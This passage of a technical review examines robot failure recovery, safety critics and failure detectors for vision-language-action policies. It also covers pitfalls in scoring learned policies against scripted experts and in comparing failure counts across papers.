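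In simulation, Recova succeeded in 78.8% of trials on LIBERO-Pro, a benchmark that rearranges familiar scenes and changes the instructions. The best earlier system succeeded in 71.7%. On MolmoSpaces, which covers picking, placing, opening and closing, Recova scored 64.9% and the best earlier system scored 38.0%. In these tests, the repairs were programs that took over when the task policy stalled or ran out of time, and they could finish the task. Earlier publications report that task policies of the same type scored 33.5% and 36.0% on the two benchmarks when used alone.

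### Why fewer people had to step in

Liu and colleagues tracked human takeovers across four rounds of practice at drawing a tile. A person took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth.

Most of this drop came from improvements in the task policy, which completed one of eight episodes in the first round and six of seven in the last. A verified repair ends an episode, so at most one episode in the last round can have ended with the robot repairing a failure by itself.

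Seven episodes are also too few to show that the robot no longer needs help. A robot that needed a person in a third of its episodes would get through seven without help about 6% of the time. The operator could also pause a run and adjust the scene by hand, which may not have counted as a takeover. In a later 14-minute session with all four stations running, a person was in control for 11% of the combined robot time (about six of 56 minutes).

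### Retrying, adding repairs and screening actions

A robot can also try again. *FAR* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026) returns the arm to its starting position, leaves the objects where they are and adjusts the policy before the next attempt. It uses a value network to find the parts of the failed attempt where the expected reward fell most, then spends a few seconds making those actions less likely and better-rated alternatives more likely. On six simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 47.0% of the time with one attempt, 59.1% with up to five attempts and an unchanged policy, and 63.4% with FAR. About three-quarters of the gain therefore came from retrying alone. On a real arm, FAR raised success by 11.7 percentage points across three tasks, or seven more successes in 60 episodes. The robot had up to three attempts per episode, and a person judged each attempt.

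Hao and colleagues also tried checking for falling values during an attempt instead of afterwards. Success averaged 56.2%, lower than the 68.3% for plain retrying on the same tasks, because the robot kept returning to places it had already been. Recovery RL's maze robot got stuck in a similar way. When a failed attempt does no damage, it can be better to let the robot finish and learn from the result.

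Ding, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Zetta ζ*, keep the task policy fixed and add small programs around it. Some, which they call critics, detect problems such as a lost grasp. A supervising AI agent then decides whether to start the matching repair. The task policy regains control only when the problem has gone and the robot's contact with the object is steady. Between batches of runs, other agents group the failures and write new critics and repairs. In one task, placing a wine bottle in a bowl, success rose from 15% to 95% after they added a check that the gripper was still holding the bottle. Across 18 simulated kitchen tasks, success rose from 73.6% to 93.6%. On LIBERO-Pro, success rose from 32.0% to 71.1% over all four settings tested, and the 90.8% that Ding and colleagues report covers only two of them. Since the task policy never changes, these gains come from the added programs and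 any extra attempts they allow. All the results are from simulation, where a program can read directly whether an object is in the gripper.

*DreamAvoid* (2026) describes a system that tries to prevent failures at critical moments, such as just before a plug meets a socket. A small network detects when such a moment is near. The robot then holds still for about two seconds while the task policy proposes eight movements, a world model generates a short video of each outcome, and a value network picks the best. On four real tasks with 40 trials each, the robot succeeded in 116 of 160 trials (72.5%), compared with 78 (48.8%) for the task policy alone. Choosing among the eight at random gave only 45.0%, so the improvement depended on the scoring. The team also examined 42 failures in which the value network had scored the movement that caused the failure. In 36 of them, it had rated the movement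 as hazardous, but the robot made it anyway because the other seven scored no better. The system had no recovery policy to switch to and no rule for stopping like the one in UNISafe.

### Which failures a robot can repair

*FLARE* (2026) separates failures that a retry can fix, such as an unstable grasp, from those that require resetting an object first, such as a toppled cup. The order of repairs can also matter. If a coffee capsule is trapped under a machine's lid, the robot has to open the lid before it can move the capsule. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) adds that a failure can leave the gripper in an awkward position even when the objects have hardly moved, so the robot may also have to correct its own posture.

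Robots sometimes fail to recover from failures that are repairable in principle. In one case in *RESETTLE* (2026), a gripper picked up two objects by accident, and the recovery that followed did not correct the grasp. In a pouring task in *RobotWorld* (2026), an AI agent controlling a robot knocked over the bottle, tried to grasp it with one arm and then the other, and ran out of time with the bottle still on its side. Better skills or more time might have solved both problems.

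A robot can prevent a glass from breaking but cannot repair it afterwards, whereas it can undo some spills. It could pick up spilled sweets one by one, but it cannot put spilled water back in the cup, and wiping up coffee may not save a laptop underneath. Setting a tipped cup upright therefore fully repairs the failure only if the cup was empty. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) count object damage and unrecoverable task states as safety failures, along with harm to people. Recova's real-robot tasks used pencils, rings and tiles, which normally survive a fall, and did not test fragile objects or liquids.

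Recovery can also cause damage, since a policy that pushes down a stuck ring could break something more delicate. FAR adds small random movements to its retries, and Hao and colleagues list safer exploration during recovery as future work. Near fragile objects, a robot would need a safety critic to check its recovery actions as well as its ordinary ones.

A reliable repair skill also changes how cautious the critic should be. Suppose an override takes five seconds and always prevents the failure. If the robot can repair the failure in 50 seconds, the override saves time on average only when the chance of failure is above 10%. If a person needs ten minutes to clear up broken glass, the override saves time on average when the chance is above about 0.8%, and counting the cost of the glass would lower that threshold further. A critic trained on a single yes-or-no failure signal cannot apply both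 thresholds, because it does not predict which kind of failure is coming.

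## What a score against a scripted expert shows

A robot can avoid failures by doing very little, so a safety result also needs a measure of how well the robot does its job. For FARL's simulated tasks, Li and colleagues report the return before and after practice, scaled so that a scripted expert's return is 100. A score of 90 doesn't mean that the robot succeeds 90% as often as the expert, or that it is within 10% of the best possible result.

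### How a scripted expert works

FARL's simulated tasks come from Meta-World, which includes an expert policy for every task. *Expert Trajectories*, part of the Farama Foundation's Meta-World documentation, gives example code in which the policy takes the current observation and returns an action at each step until the task succeeds. The policy does not learn during use.

According to McLean and colleagues, the observation is a list of 39 numbers. Eighteen give the current position of the gripper, how far its fingers are open, and the position and orientation of up to two objects. Another 18 give the same information for the previous moment, and the last three give the goal's position.

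An engineer could write a pushing script from these numbers alone. Suppose a puck is at (0, 60) on the table, in centimetres, and the target is 10 cm away at (6, 68). The script could work in three stages:

1. Raise the gripper and move it above (−3, 56), which is 5 cm behind the puck on the line to the target.
2. Lower the gripper to the table.
3. Move towards the target until the puck arrives, and return to the first stage if the puck slides off the line.

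The documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, describes an even simpler script, which is a list of arm poses calculated from the known positions of a cube and a bowl. Because the list is fixed, this script can't respond if the cube slips, unlike one that reads the positions at every step.

Knowing exact positions gives the script a large advantage, but FARL's simulated policies receive them too, so the comparison is fair in this respect. It would be less fair to a policy that works from camera images, like the one in *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), which succeeded in 74.5% of attempts across Meta-World's 50 tasks. The script also benefits from its author's knowledge of how to push a puck.

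Even an expert with this information can fail. *Segment to Focus* (2026) reports success rates for the experts that supplied its training data on ten Meta-World tasks. They succeeded every time on eight tasks, including pushing, but only 91.7% of the time at opening a door and 77.2% at inserting a peg. These experts may not be Meta-World's own scripts. Li and colleagues do not report a success rate for their expert.

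### With and without a baseline

The simplest way to compute the score is as a percentage of the script's return:

score = 100 × R / R_script

Many researchers also subtract the return of a policy that acts at random:

score = 100 × (R − R_random) / (R_script − R_random)

*Segment to Focus* uses this second form, so a policy that matches the expert gets the top score and one that acts at random gets zero. Li and colleagues describe their returns as "normalized relative to an expert script policy's performance", which suggests the first form, but they give no formula.

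In a hypothetical task, every episode lasts 500 steps, and the robot earns 2 points per step until the object reaches the target and 10 points per step afterwards. The script always gets the object there at step 100, for a return of 4,200. A learned policy always does so at step 200, for 3,400, and a random policy never does, for 1,000. As a percentage of the script's return, the learned policy scores 81 and the random policy scores 24, even though the random policy never completes the task. Subtracting the random policy's return from both the learned policy's and the script's returns before dividing lowers the learned policy's score to 75.

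The choice matters much more if the rewards can be negative. *Improving Offline RL by Blending Heuristics* (2023) subtracts 10 from each Meta-World reward and then divides by 10, so rewards run from −1 to 0. In the example, the three returns become −80 for the script, −160 for the learned policy and −400 for the random one. Without a baseline, the learned policy now scores 200 and the random policy 500, so the worst policy seems best. With the baseline, the scores are still 75 and 0.

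Some of the methods that Li and colleagues compared with FARL had negative returns, so this is a practical concern for their benchmark. The paper doesn't include the script's raw return, which would resolve much of the uncertainty.

### High returns without success

Meta-World's designers intended its reward functions to help robots learn. In the newer set, each geometric condition, such as the gripper holding the object, contributes a value between 0 and 1 that rises as the robot comes closer to meeting it. The main way to combine two conditions a and b is the *Hamacher product*:

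H(a, b) = ab / (a + b − ab)

The reward is 10 times the combined value. If the grip rates 0.8 and the object's closeness to the goal rates 0.5, the combined value is 0.44 and the robot gets 4.4 points for that step. A robot that freezes in this position keeps getting 4.4 points per step without finishing the task.

The table adds such a robot and two others to the invented task. Scores are simple percentages of the script's return.

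| Behaviour | Success rate | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes at step 50 every time | 100% | 4,600 | 110 |
| Script: finishes at step 100 every time | 100% | 4,200 | 100 |
| Finishes at step 50 in 80% of episodes, otherwise never | 80% | 3,880 | 92 |
| Finishes at step 200 every time | 100% | 3,400 | 81 |
| Freezes with the object partway to the goal | 0% | 2,200 | 52 |

The policy that fails in a fifth of its episodes outscores one that always succeeds, because it is faster when it succeeds. The first row also shows that scores can exceed 100. The scripted expert may not be optimal, so a learned policy can beat it by moving faster or taking a shorter path.

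Meta-World's standard measure, the success rate, avoids this problem. *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer* (2025) uses it as the normalised score, so a score of 80 means that 80% of attempts succeeded. The success rate ignores how quickly the robot finishes the task.

### Two versions of the reward

McLean and colleagues call Meta-World's older set of reward functions V1 and the newer set V2. For years, many papers did not make clear which set they used. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) reports scores for the competing methods that differ from the original Meta-World results, and attributes the difference to the change in reward functions.

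The version also affects success rates, because it changes what a policy learns. McLean and colleagues retrained three methods under both sets of rewards. Each method learns ten tasks with a single policy. The table compares the results with success rates from an earlier publication.

| Method | Earlier publication | Retrained with V1 | Retrained with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |
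| PaCo | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |

When all three methods trained on V2 rewards, Soft Modularization ranked first, narrowly ahead of MOORE. In the earlier publication it ranked last by more than 13 points, but its figure came from V1 rewards and the other two came from V2.

Dividing the robot's return by a script's return removes a difference in scale, but only if both returns use the same version of the reward. It doesn't remove a difference in how much credit each version gives for partial progress. For example, holding an object halfway to the goal might earn 4.4 points out of 10 (44%) under one version and 120 out of 1,200 (10%) under another.

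If FARL's benchmark, FailureBench, keeps the V2 scale and 500-step episodes, no controller can earn more than 5,000 per episode. FARL's return of 4,594 in Bounded Push would then be at least 92% of any script's return. Its return of 1,227 in Obstructed Push could be anywhere from 25% of the script's return upwards, depending on how well the script does there.

### Failures the script may not avoid

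Li and colleagues added new failures to the Meta-World tasks, such as touching a vase. An engineer who wrote a script for the original task had no reason to avoid these failures. The three-stage pushing script above, for example, would hit a vase standing between the puck and the target.

The V2 rewards don't encourage much care either. The V1 designers started from a task with a wall and rewarded the robot for lifting its gripper high enough to clear the wall. The V2 designers rewarded such motions only when the task required them, and McLean and colleagues note that the V2 rewards contain minimal information about avoiding obstacles.

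A careless script can make the reference too low or too high, depending on how the team evaluates it. Suppose the invented task now includes a vase, and the script hits it at step 50 in 40% of episodes. If a collision ends the episode, the script's average return drops from 4,200 to 2,560, and the careful robot that always finishes at step 200 scores 133, a third better than the expert. If the script's episodes continue after a collision, its return remains 4,200 and the same robot scores 81, about a fifth worse than the expert.

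A score based on return can't replace a failure count. FARL and Uni-O4 finished with similar returns in some simulated tasks even though FARL failed far less often. It would help to know how often the script failed. FARL failed in 3,393 episodes while practicing Fragile Push Wall. A script that could complete that task without touching the wall would be a better choice for it, even if the script earned a lower return.

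### When a script is also the teacher

FARL's recovery policy learned from scripted recoveries in simulation, and Li and colleagues then scored FARL against a script too.

*Improving Offline RL by Blending Heuristics* shows this overlap more clearly. Its Meta-World training data came from the benchmark's own scripts, with random noise added to their actions. Plain imitation did especially well on these data because a network that averages out the noise recovers the script. A score near 100 in such an experiment can mean that the robot copied the scripted expert accurately and learned nothing beyond the script.

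The overlap in FARL is smaller because its task demonstrations came from a learned policy, not a script. But the script can influence the task policy, which trains on the recovery policy's actions after each override. Giving Uni-O4 the same scripted recoveries as extra demonstrations would show how much of FARL's advantage comes from the data and how much from the override.

### Why the reference is still useful

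Raw returns from different tasks are hard to combine. A 10% improvement adds 459 points to FARL's return in Bounded Push but only 123 in Obstructed Push, so an average of raw returns mostly reflects the first task. Scoring each return against the scripted expert's makes the tasks count more equally.

The average can still mislead if one script is weak. A robot that scores 200, 70, 70 and 60 in four tasks averages 100, although it does much worse than the expert in three of them. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting a separate score for each task.

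The reference also shows whether learning was worthwhile. If a robot scores 70 after a million steps, and an engineer could write the script in a day, the script is the better tool for that task. The result may still matter to researchers, who use such tasks to prepare for others where nobody can write a good script. *Segment to Focus* reports its experts' raw returns and success rates along with the normalised scores, so readers can check how strong the reference is.

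### No script on the real arm

The returns from FARL's real arm are raw numbers, with no scripted controller's return for comparison. FARL finished with 639 in Bounded Soccer, but a reader can't tell whether that is excellent or mediocre without knowing what a competent controller would get. The straight-ahead pushing script on Li and colleagues' project page has no score. Running it for 50 episodes would have provided a reference, though a weak one because the turf is so uneven.

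Hand-built controllers can also lose much of their advantage outside simulation. *RecoveryChaining* (2025) says that controllers based on a model of the task often fail in deployment because the model is inaccurate, and proposes adding a learned recovery policy to them. A script that scores 100 in simulation might do much worse when a camera updates its object positions five times a second. FARL's simulated scores therefore don't show how a learned policy and a script would compare on the real arm.

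Yang and colleagues compared a learned efficient gait with the standard trot on a physical four-legged robot. The learned gait used 34% less energy, a result that is easy to interpret because energy has a meaning outside the experiment.

For a robot arm, success rate, time per attempt and the time people spend on repairs would serve the same purpose. Suppose a script succeeds 80% of the time in 10 seconds per attempt, and a learned policy succeeds 95% of the time in 15 seconds. If a failure adds no time beyond the attempt, the script takes 12.5 seconds per success on average and the learned policy takes 15.8. If a person spends two minutes clearing up after every failure, the script takes 42.5 seconds per success and the learned policy takes 22.1.

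### Comparing failure counts between papers

Failure counts can't be compared directly across experiments either. The table shows what counts as a failure in each of the main experiments and how much activity each total covers.

| Experiment | One failure | Counted over |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery RL | A broken constraint, such as touching an obstacle or tilting a block by 15 degrees | All of practice, combined with successes in a ratio |
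| Yang and colleagues' A1 robot | A fall | 296 minutes of hardware time, across three skills |
| SafeExplorer | A fall that ends the episode | All of task training in simulation, averaged over ten runs |
| UNISafe, Jenga tower | A collapsed tower | 50 replays of attempts that had ended in a collapse |
| FARL, simulation | An episode with a failure in it | A million steps of practice |
| FARL, real arm | A failing time step, according to the paper | 50 practice episodes per task |
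| SEVI, USB connector | A forbidden contact zone entered or too much force, counted once however long it lasts | A three-hour practice session |
| Recova, real arms | A task left unfinished, even after any repairs | 20 test trials per task |

The results of FARL and SEVI on real arms aren't comparable, and the similarity of their percentages is a coincidence. FARL reduced failures by 73.1% compared with Uni-O4, and SEVI reduced unsafe events by 73.2% compared with SERL, from 56 to 15 per session. FARL's figure apparently counts time steps, while SEVI's counts events, and the tasks and competing methods also differ. FARL's 73.1% on the real arm isn't comparable with its own 43.6% in simulation either, because the simulation figure counts episodes.

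Converting the counts to hourly rates still gives little evidence of which method would protect a given robot better. The A1 fell less than once an hour, while the simulated Go1 in SafeExplorer fell about 20 times an hour. But the A1 had conventional controllers to help it, whereas Daneshmand and colleagues trained the Go1's task policy from scratch.

Results from finished policies should be grouped separately from results during learning. UNISafe's 8% collapse rate comes from replays of failed attempts, so the rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower. In Recova's 87.5% success rate, a toppled object doesn't count against the robot if the robot stands it up again and completes the task, whereas SEVI would count an unsafe event even if the robot recovered by itself.

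A percentage reduction also depends on how often the unprotected robot fails. SafeExplorer reduced falls by a factor of 255 on one simulated robot and 21 on another, using the same method and the same definition of a fall. Ranking two systems by such factors would require running both on the same robot and task, with the same definition of failure and the same amount of practice. The comparison would also have to count failures during preparation, whether staged or not, which the headline figures for Recovery RL, SafeExplorer, FARL and SEVI leave out.

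## How far the results carry over to other tasks

A laboratory that gives its robot a new job needs to know which parts of an existing safety system it can keep. Good results on several tasks can support three different claims:

- The method works on each task if engineers train a new critic and recovery policy for it.
- A trained critic keeps working when the conditions of its own task change, such as when the glass stands on a darker table.
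- A trained critic works on a task it has never seen, such as when a critic trained on pushing glasses supervises an arm that stacks them.

Most of the evidence concerns retraining. Thananjeyan and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Shithil and Liu all made new recordings and trained new safety components for every task. Their averages show that engineers can repeat the procedure, but not that a critic trained on one task would help with another. Li and colleagues report 30 to 60 minutes of remote control per task, so ten new tasks would take 5 to 10 hours. The range of tasks is also narrow, since all seven of FARL's involve pushing or kicking an object across a surface.

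Fewer experiments test a trained critic under changed conditions. SEVI's critic missed more failures when the scene changed. The latent safety filter for Skittles bags worked with other colours but not with stiffer bags.

### Large and small gains

Even with retraining, the benefit varies a lot between tasks. Compared with a risk-only critic, SEVI reduced unsafe events by 57% with the USB connector, 30% with the block stack and 13% with the nut. That range is a better guide to how SEVI would do on a new task than the average of 34%, though it comes from only three tasks.

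Shithil and Liu say the nut task is difficult because it has several phases, and the robot can fail while grasping the nut, carrying it or fitting it onto the peg. Even in the ordinary scene, the critic raised an alarm in only 66% of failing runs with the nut, compared with 92% with the blocks. But the USB task also has several phases, since the robot has to pick up the connector before inserting it, and SEVI helped most there. The variety of failures may matter more than the number of phases. The robot can drop the nut, move it out of reach or jam it, and the critic has to learn to detect each of these failures from limited data.

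A critic that looks ahead may help more when objects move fast. In simulation, one of FARL's larger reductions in failures came on the task with a rolling ball, where the robot has little chance to correct a bad kick. Speed can't be the whole explanation, though, because FARL also did well at pushing an object past a stationary vase.

Results with moving obstacles are mixed. Recovery RL succeeded clearly less often than its best competitor in only one simulated task, lifting a block while a second arm swept through the workspace. But on a real arm, FARL had fewer failures than Uni-O4 while a person moved a flower around. Each of these features appears in only one or two tasks, which also differ in other ways, so an engineer can't yet use a description of a task to predict the gain.

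### A critic pretrained on an easier task

Srinivasan and colleagues designed SQRL, short for "safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning", so that a robot could reuse its critic on a new task. The robot first learns in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator, then moves to a harder task where they matter. The reward, physics and starting positions can change between the two, but the robot's observations and actions and the definition of failure stay the same.

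During pretraining, the task policy and the critic learn together. On the new task, the critic removes risky actions from the task policy's choices:

π_safe(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) if Q_risk(s, a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

The program samples a set of actions, discards those whose estimated risk is above the threshold and chooses among the rest, favouring actions to which the task policy assigns a higher probability. If none passes, the robot takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. An extra term in the training objective also discourages the task policy from proposing risky actions. The published algorithm updates the task policy during the new task but leaves the critic unchanged. With the default threshold of 0.1 and discount factor of 0.7, the critic can reject an action up to six steps before a failure that is certain to happen.

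All the experiments were in simulation. A four-legged robot called Minitaur learned to walk at 0.3 m/s and then had to reach 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time while learning the faster gait. With the same kind of pretraining but no critic, it fell about three times as often. In a variant of this task, the target speed stayed the same but the friction under the feet rose by 25%.

In another task, a five-fingered hand learned to rotate a cube by a quarter turn and then had to rotate it by an additional eighth of a turn. It dropped the cube less often with SQRL than with any competing method. However, ordinary training without the critic produced a policy that rotated the cube better, and Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that the critic could be too cautious on the new task.

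In the third task, a point had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or taking a longer way round. It fell into the lava in only 1% of attempts. Srinivasan and colleagues do not explain how this task changed after pretraining, so the result provides little evidence about transfer.

These results go beyond retraining, because the same critic was used for two versions of a task. But the new versions were close to the old ones. A robot that walks a third faster still falls in much the same way, and a cube that turns further still drops from the same hand. The friction test changed the conditions rather than the task, and the other two tests are at most a small step towards an unseen task.

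Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that SQRL keeps the risk below the threshold throughout learning on the new task. The proof assumes that the critic is exact and that the pretraining data cover every state and action the robot will meet. The second assumption fails on new tasks, which is the main reason they are difficult for a critic. Srinivasan and colleagues list unfamiliar inputs to the critic as a subject for further work.

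### Detecting failure on unseen tasks

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA), like the one Recova builds on, is a large policy that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Because one VLA can attempt many tasks, training a separate failure detector for each task would be impractical. Gu, Ju and colleagues note in *SAFE* (2025) that VLAs succeed in 80% to 90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30% to 60% at new ones.

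The detector uses the numbers in the VLA's last layer, just before the model produces an action. In the version with the best average on unseen tasks, a small network converts these numbers into a score between 0 and 1 at each decision, and the detector adds up the scores as the run continues. Training requires only a success or failure label for each run, so nobody has to mark when the run went wrong. Conformal prediction on successful runs sets a threshold that changes over time.

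Gu and colleagues kept some tasks out of the detector's training data. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the percentage chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would give 50.

| Policy and simulated benchmark | Tasks used in training | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 72.7 | 73.5 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 90.1 | 80.4 |
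| π0, LIBERO | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 89.5 | 84.8 |
| Average | 81.4 | 78.0 |

On average, the detector lost little accuracy on unseen tasks, where the best competing method reached 73.9. These are the strongest results so far for transfer to an unseen task, but the LIBERO tasks were new only to the detector. The policies had already been trained on that benchmark.

The results were much weaker on a real Franka arm. Gu and colleagues collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, stacking blocks and unfolding a cloth, and held out three tasks at a time. They report that their method did best on the unseen tasks, but that no method scored above 64.

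The difference may be due to how varied the failures were. When π0-FAST failed in LIBERO, its actions typically became unstable and the arm moved into strange positions, whatever the task, so the detector could learn one pattern and recognize it in other tasks. The real tasks and their failures were more varied, and a plot of the policy's internal features showed no clear separation between failed and successful runs.

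On unseen tasks, the detector raised more false alarms than the chosen limit in three of five settings, probably because the alarm threshold was calibrated on runs from the training tasks.

### Changed scenes and reworded instructions

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested how well the same kind of detector works with clutter, different lighting, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions. They first ran the policy with slightly altered versions of familiar scenes and instructions, for example adding a soft toy or replacing "pick up" with "grab", and added these runs to the detector's training and calibration data.

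The table shows the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failing runs that raise an alarm. Each figure is an average over nine alarm settings and 30 random seeds.

| Policy | Ordinary detector | With altered runs added | Alarm in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real arm | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
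| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The altered runs helped in every case. But with π0 on the real arm, raising an alarm in every run would have scored higher than either detector (last column). The improved detector reached an F1 of only 0.67 even at its most sensitive setting, so it was still missing many failures or raising many false alarms. An alarm in every run would be useless in practice because the robot would never finish anything, but F1 doesn't reflect this because it doesn't count successful runs that are correctly left alone.

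Rajaprakash and colleagues also report areas under the ROC curve, but they calculate them from a limited set of alarm settings, so the figures aren't comparable with those in *SAFE*. Some of their real test runs included new tasks as well as changed scenes. The results don't separate new tasks from changed scenes and mainly support a claim about changed conditions.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid the need for failed runs altogether. Their detector combines two signals. One is the distance between the policy's current internal features f and those it produced on its own training data:

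distance = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here μ is the average of the training features and Σ describes how they vary together. A deviation counts more in directions where the training features varied little.

The other signal is how much consecutive plans differ where they overlap. These policies predict a sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so each plan partly overlaps with the next. The program divides the difference by the robot's speed, because an error of a centimetre matters more in a slow, precise movement, and smooths the result over time. It raises an alarm if either signal passes its threshold.

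The team tested two policies, X-VLA and π0.5, on six real tasks, with about 80 runs of each policy per task. They scored the detector by the area under its precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores the share of runs that fail. The detector scored between 0.86 and 1.00 with X-VLA and between 0.63 and 0.96 with π0.5. On LIBERO-Plus, which alters the scenes and instructions of LIBERO tasks, it averaged 0.94 with X-VLA and 0.72 with π0.5. The same method can therefore be much more reliable with one policy than with another, although part of the difference may reflect how often each policy failed.

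These results support using the detector after retraining and under changed conditions, but the main experiments do not test it on a task missing from the policy's training data. Refitting the detector took only about an hour of computing for one of the real tasks and requires no staged failures. Seligmann and colleagues note that the detector can miss failures in which the policy remains confident, for example when it stops or ignores its instruction.

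### An alarm without a recovery

None of these three detectors moves the robot out of trouble, so after an alarm the robot has to stop or a person has to take over. Seligmann and colleagues leave building a system for that takeover to future work. These detectors also judge how a whole run is going, while a safety critic judges a single proposed action.

The detectors in *SAFE* also predict a different kind of failure, because a run counts as failed if the robot doesn't complete its task. An arm that stops halfway without touching anything has therefore failed, even though one that knocks over a vase and then completes its task has succeeded. A detector could score perfectly on unseen tasks and still raise no alarm before the robot breaks something. Kim and colleagues warn against treating task success or general robustness as direct evidence of safety, and their warning applies here.

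### Why each part is hard to transfer

What counts as failure depends on the task. Tilting a glass by 45 degrees is a failure when the robot is pushing it across a table but necessary when the robot is pouring from it. A critic trained on the pushing task would steer the robot away from pouring. SQRL avoids this problem by keeping the definition of failure the same across tasks.

Thresholds depend on the task too. Shithil and Liu set SEVI's risk threshold at 0.44 for the block stack and 0.65 for the USB connector, so an action with a risk score of 0.5 would trigger the recovery policy for the block stack but go ahead for the USB connector.

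The risk of an action also depends on what the robot does next. Suppose an arm nudges a glass towards the edge of a table. A beginner's policy then knocks it off 30% of the time, and a well-trained policy 2% of the time. A critic trained equally on both would estimate the risk at about 16%, far too high for the well-trained policy. Srinivasan and colleagues describe this problem and try to reduce it by training their critic mostly on recent runs in which it was already rejecting risky actions. Even so, early in training the critic rejected so many safe actions that they had to calculate its training targets as if the robot would continue without the critic.

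A laboratory that replaces its VLA would need to retrain any detector that uses the VLA's internal features, even if the tasks stayed the same. In SimplerEnv, Gu and colleagues had to train separate detectors for two robots because the robots' policies had different internal features.

Whether a recovery movement works depends on the geometry of the scene. Pulling a glass back from the edge of an empty table is sensible, but the same movement causes a collision if a vase stands behind the glass. SQRL and the three VLA detectors have no recovery policy, so their results don't show whether recovery movements transfer to other tasks. Recova's repair skills could in principle serve several tasks, but its developers haven't yet tested that.

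### A failure model for many tasks

Li and colleagues propose pretraining large failure world models on many tasks and types of robot, in the hope that the models would predict unfamiliar failures in new settings. FARL's design helps here because its world model doesn't need retraining when the task policy changes. Different tasks also share many physical events. For example, a glass slides off a table in much the same way whether the robot was pushing it or reaching past it.

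Tasks would still differ in what counts as a failure. An engineer could train the shared model to predict physical events, such as a fall, a tilt or a strong contact force, and then specify which of them count as failures in each task. The model would also need the same form of input for every task. FARL's current world model receives the positions of a few objects, and the list of objects changes from task to task. Li and colleagues plan to add camera images and touch sensing, which would make sharing the model easier but prediction harder.

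An operator needs 10 to 20 minutes to record the failures for one of FARL's real tasks, so collecting data for a hundred tasks would take 17 to 33 hours of deliberate failures. Simulation could supply some of these failures. When Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a detector in simulation and calibrated it on altered runs from the real arm, its F1 score was 0.52, compared with 0.48 for a detector trained and calibrated on a smaller set of real runs. But they found that adding many more kinds of altered scenes and instructions generally made detection worse, so a larger and more varied data set won't necessarily produce a better failure model.

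A direct test of the proposal would keep whole tasks out of the training data and count failures while the robot learned those tasks. It would compare the shared model with a model trained for each task and with no safeguard. Both models would use the same recovery policy, so that any difference between them came from their predictions.
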